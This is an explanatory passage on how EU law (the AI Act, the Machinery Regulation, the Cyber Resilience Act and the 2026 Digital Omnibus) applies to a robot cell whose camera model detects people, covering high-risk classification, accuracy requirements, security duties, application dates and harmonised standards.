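Simple hardware provides stronger evidence because an inspector can confirm that a one-way gateway has no path for data in the other direction. The reactor needs an inward path for its set-points, but engineers can restrict that path to a small program that accepts two numbers every ten minutes and discards everything else. They can review the whole program and test it at the limits of each permitted range.

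## A machine with an AI safety function under European law

Before selling a machine in the European Union, the manufacturer has to show that the machine meets the law, and for some machines an outside assessor has to agree. Three laws affect the robot cell whose camera model stops the robot when a person enters. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, the Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the first two laws interact. Since then, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to the cell.

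### Is the camera model high-risk?

Article 6(1) of the AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if two conditions hold. First, the system is a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product. Second, that law requires a third party to assess the product. The third party is a **notified body**, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do these assessments.

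The Omnibus redefined a safety component as any component intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property, or any component whose failure or malfunction endangers them. The camera model qualifies because of its purpose. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger somebody. The cell's scheduling assistant therefore falls outside the definition as long as its isolation works.

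The exception matters for a system like the chemical reactor's set-point model, which is meant to increase the yield but could cause the vessel to burst. It is unclear whether causing a burst would count as a "failure or malfunctioning" if the model had worked as trained, and the Omnibus defines neither word.

### Who has to assess it?

The second condition depends on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which lists risky products in its own Annex I. For products in Part A, the manufacturer always needs a notified body. For products in Part B, the manufacturer may do the assessment alone only if it has followed harmonised standards that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers assess unlisted products themselves.

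The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories in Part A. Most are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. One consists of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another covers machinery with built-in systems of this kind.

It is unclear whether a frozen camera model counts as "self-evolving", a term the Machinery Regulation does not define. On a narrow reading, the behaviour must keep changing in operation, which excludes a frozen model. On a broad reading, it is enough that the behaviour evolved during training. The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but under it the strictest assessment would apply mainly to systems that careful manufacturers do not build, since in the classification table of ISO/IEC TR 5469 no model inside a safety function may learn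 during operation.

On the narrow reading, the camera model's treatment also depends on who sells it.

| Camera model | Sold separately as a protective device | Built in by the maker of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning in operation | Part A: notified body | Part A: notified body, for the learning system only |
| Frozen | Part B, as a device that detects people: notified body, unless the maker follows suitable harmonised standards | Robot cells are not listed: the manufacturer assesses the cell alone |

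The same frozen model, with the same chance of missing a person, can therefore undergo outside assessment in one case but not in the other. A camera model built into the press would be treated differently again, because hand-fed metal presses are themselves listed in Part B.

This determines whether the model is high-risk under the AI Act. It is high-risk in the top row but not in the bottom right, because no third party has to assess the cell there. The bottom left is less certain, since the manufacturer needs a notified body only if suitable standards are missing. Recital 20 of the Omnibus (recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law) describes products that contain high-risk AI even though their manufacturers may still choose a procedure based on standards, which suggests that this model is high-risk too.

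The Commission could remove the anomaly by amending the list. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Frozen models that protect people from robots appear to meet both of these. The rest of this section assumes that the camera model is high-risk.

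A notified body would give the model the independent review that SMIRK lacked. Its staff must not have designed, sold or bought the product, and their pay must not depend on the number or results of their assessments. The body must refuse the certificate if the product does not meet the requirements. An independent assessor would still need a way to decide how many test pictures are enough.

The factory that buys the cell also takes on the manufacturer's duties if it makes a **substantial modification**. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that makes new protective measures necessary. Suppose the factory retrains the model on its own pictures, the model gets worse at detecting kneeling people, and the factory has to add a light curtain connected to the safety controls. The factory would then have to assess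 the modified cell as if it had built the cell itself. The definition is harder to apply if the factory fixes the problem with more training, because the definition refers to guards, protective devices and mechanical strength.

### What Articles 9 and 15 require

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout their life.

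- **Accuracy:** the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, must state the level of accuracy and the measures behind it in the instructions for use.
- **Robustness:** the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe arrangements are among the possible means. If a system continues to learn, its developers must also limit the risk that biased outputs become the inputs for later decisions.
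- **Cybersecurity:** the system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

Article 15 contains no numbers, and a declared accuracy can mislead a buyer. Suppose the instructions for the robot cell state that the camera model detects 99.9 percent of people who enter. If workers enter 18 times a day, the model misses somebody about once every 56 days. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, the hourly rate is

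(18 / 24) × 0.001 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁴

This is 750 times the upper limit for SIL 2. To get below that limit, the model would have to miss fewer than one entry in 750,000. The manufacturer could meet the duty to declare the accuracy with either figure, so the risk assessment has to establish whether the level of accuracy is appropriate.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to assess risks through a **risk management system**, a documented process that continues for as long as the product is in use. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. It evaluates these risks, along with any found by monitoring the product after sale, and takes measures to address them. It should first eliminate or reduce risks through design, then control those that remain, and finally inform and, where appropriate,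 train the users. Machine builders already follow much the same order. The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must both be acceptable.

Providers must also test the system before sale against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. In SMIRK's safety case, the limit for repeated misses differed between the requirements and the results, which shows why it matters to define thresholds before testing. Article 9 does not prescribe the thresholds, so a provider could still choose a lenient one.

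Safety engineers would find most of this familiar, and a manufacturer that already manages risks under another EU law can add the AI-specific risks to its existing process. The greater change is that the process must consider new risks, such as poisoned training images.

### How the Omnibus changed the treatment of machinery

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, in addition to the product law. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under the laws in Section B, which has covered cars and aircraft from the start, and the product law has to incorporate the rest.

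The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Article 6(1) still determines whether the camera model is high-risk, but Articles 9 and 15 no longer bind its manufacturer directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the health and safety requirements for machines. It does this through **delegated acts**, rules that the Commission writes under a power given by Parliament and the member states, either of which can block them.

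The new requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, as well as Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring after sale and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents. They must offer a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission publishes them, Articles 9 and 15 give manufacturers a good idea of what the requirements will be, though not of their wording.

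### Tampering and connected products

The Machinery Regulation's own security requirements apply whether or not a machine contains AI. Under section 1.1.9 of Annex III, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also be able to show which safety software is installed, and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. In the robot cell, the critical data would include the camera model's parameters and the threshold for stopping the robot.

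Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires a log of interventions and of safety software installed after sale, kept available for five years after each upload. After an attack like Triton, investigators could use such a log to see what had changed, unless the attackers had altered it too. If a manufacturer obtains a certificate under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme, the machine is presumed to meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 as far as the certificate covers them.

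These rules protect the model once it is in the machine. If someone poisoned the training images earlier, the installed parameters will still match those the manufacturer approved, and the log will contain no record of an intervention.

The **Cyber Resilience Act**, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess the security risks, ship the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, protect it against unauthorised access, and keep its essential functions available during an attack. They must also list the product's software components and supply security updates for a support period of normally at least five years. If attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the product, the manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it.

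Where technically feasible, manufacturers must supply security updates separately from new functions. This makes a safety controller easier to patch, because engineers have fewer changes to check. Separating the updates helps less with a poisoned model, which may need retraining and full verification.

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity under that act covers those requirements. The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, so a camera model that withstands every attack but cannot recognise a kneeling fitter would still fail Article 15.

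The rule no longer applies directly to the robot cell. It is part of Article 42 of the AI Act and counts towards compliance with Article 15, and neither article applies to machinery any longer. The Commission would have to write a similar rule into its delegated acts. If it does not, the manufacturer may have to demonstrate security twice, under the Cyber Resilience Act and under the Machinery Regulation.

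### Application dates

The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in products, which were due to apply from 2 August 2027, and those for the uses listed in Annex III, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

| Date | What applies | Effect on the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus enters into force | Machinery moves to Section B |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Applies if the cell is a connected product |
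| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive | Rules on corruption and self-evolving systems begin |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure | None |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties | Secure design, updates, declaration of conformity |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk systems in Section A products | None directly, but the delegated acts for machinery must apply by this date |

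The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply for about eighteen months, from January 2027 to August 2028, without the new requirements for high-risk AI. A camera model sold in that period still has to meet the general rules for safe control systems.

The Omnibus also favours old designs of Section A products. If a company sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A manufacturer that greatly improves its model after August 2028 must then comply in full, while a competitor can keep selling a weaker, unchanged model without doing so. It is still unclear whether retraining alone counts as a significant change. The Commission will have to decide whether to give machinery a similar exemption.

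### How a harmonised standard creates a presumption

Laws like these set goals, but engineers need more detail to build to. The Commission therefore asks the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard for particular legal requirements. It checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. From then on, authorities must assume that a product following this **harmonised standard** meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise (the presumption of conformity).

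The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. A standard on detecting people that does not address poisoned data, for example, would give the manufacturer no presumption about poisoning. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that does not apply them has to demonstrate by other means that its product meets the law. If the product is in Part B of the machinery list, such a manufacturer also has to pay for an assessment by a notified body.

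If the standards organisations don't deliver harmonised standards, the Commission can write **common specifications**, which have the same effect. Until there are standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation, the Omnibus provides that a high-risk system that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards is also presumed to meet the new AI requirements for machinery. The manufacturer of a Part B product may still need a notified body, because assessing the product without one requires standards specific to that category, and the AI Act's standards are meant for systems of every kind.

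#### The state of the standards

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards for the AI Act. The drafts that matter most for the cell are prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025. In July 2026 the committee still needed time to publish the standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

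Their lateness was a main reason for the postponement, but the new dates do not depend on them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note from 20 November, says that the legislator chose fixed dates and advises companies not to count on a further extension.

ETSI's standard EN 304 223, dated December 2025, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles run from design to the end of the system's life. The standard grew out of a British government code of practice and covers risks such as poisoned data. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI did not write EN 304 223 to fulfil it. A manufacturer can use the standard as a checklist for protecting the cell's training pictures, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

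#### What the manufacturer can rely on today

Until harmonised standards appear, manufacturers must base their risk assessment on current technical standards, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). To avoid liability, they should also consider the state of science and technology. For the robot cell, this means IEC 62061 for the control system, IEC 62443 for security and ISO/IEC TR 5469 for the model. ISO/IEC TS 22440 will be more useful once complete. None of these creates a presumption that a trained model is safe enough, so the manufacturer has to argue in its technical file that it is.

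A manufacturer can avoid much of the uncertainty by using a laser scanner to stop the robot and the camera model only to move it out of the way early. The scanner can follow established standards for protective devices, and the model is then not a safety component, as long as its failure endangers nobody. This does not work if the machine has to distinguish a person from a workpiece, because a scanner cannot do that.

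### Does the AI Act duplicate machinery law or fill its gaps?

Manufacturers who want less regulation argue that a machine should not have to satisfy two laws covering the same hazard. Supporters of applying the AI Act directly reply that product law was not written for trained models. The Omnibus contains both arguments. According to recital 42, applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps". According to recital 37, the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and attacks by third parties.

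The complaint about duplicated assessment is only partly right. Even for products in Section A, the manufacturer follows a single assessment procedure, the one in the product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. The duplication is more in the surrounding work, since manufacturers have to reconcile two sets of definitions, documents and standards. Notified bodies that already assess Section A products also have to apply for a second designation, under the AI Act, by 28 January 2028.

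The EU could have chosen a milder remedy for machinery. For products that stay in Section A, the Commission can limit individual AI Act requirements where the product law already gives equal or better protection. This requires comparing the rules one by one before dropping any. For machinery, the EU removed the direct requirements first and told the Commission to write the replacements afterwards. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, says the change came at short notice and long remained contentious.

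Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism of the Omnibus. She considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks they mainly postpone those demands. Her criticism fits a lift or a medical device better than the robot cell, whose manufacturer is now subject to a different law. But if the delegated acts closely follow Articles 9 and 15, the manufacturer's daily work may hardly change.

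There is a good technical reason to keep the rules in machinery law. The engineers who calculate the robot's stopping distance should also consider how often the camera misses a person, and a single set of requirements makes it harder to divide these questions between two teams. Nolte and colleagues make a similar argument about cars, starting from the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

One of the gaps concerns the factory that uses the cell. Article 26 of the AI Act obliges users of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. This article no longer applies to machinery, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. Employers still have duties under workplace safety law, but these were not written for models that drift. If winter light makes the camera less reliable, the factory is likely to notice before the manufacturer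 does.

The other gap arises if the Commission is late with its delegated acts, or if Parliament or the member states object to them. There will then be no specific requirements for high-risk AI in machinery on 2 August 2028, because the Omnibus provides no substitute. For lifts, the AI Act's requirements apply on that date even if the standards for lifts are late.
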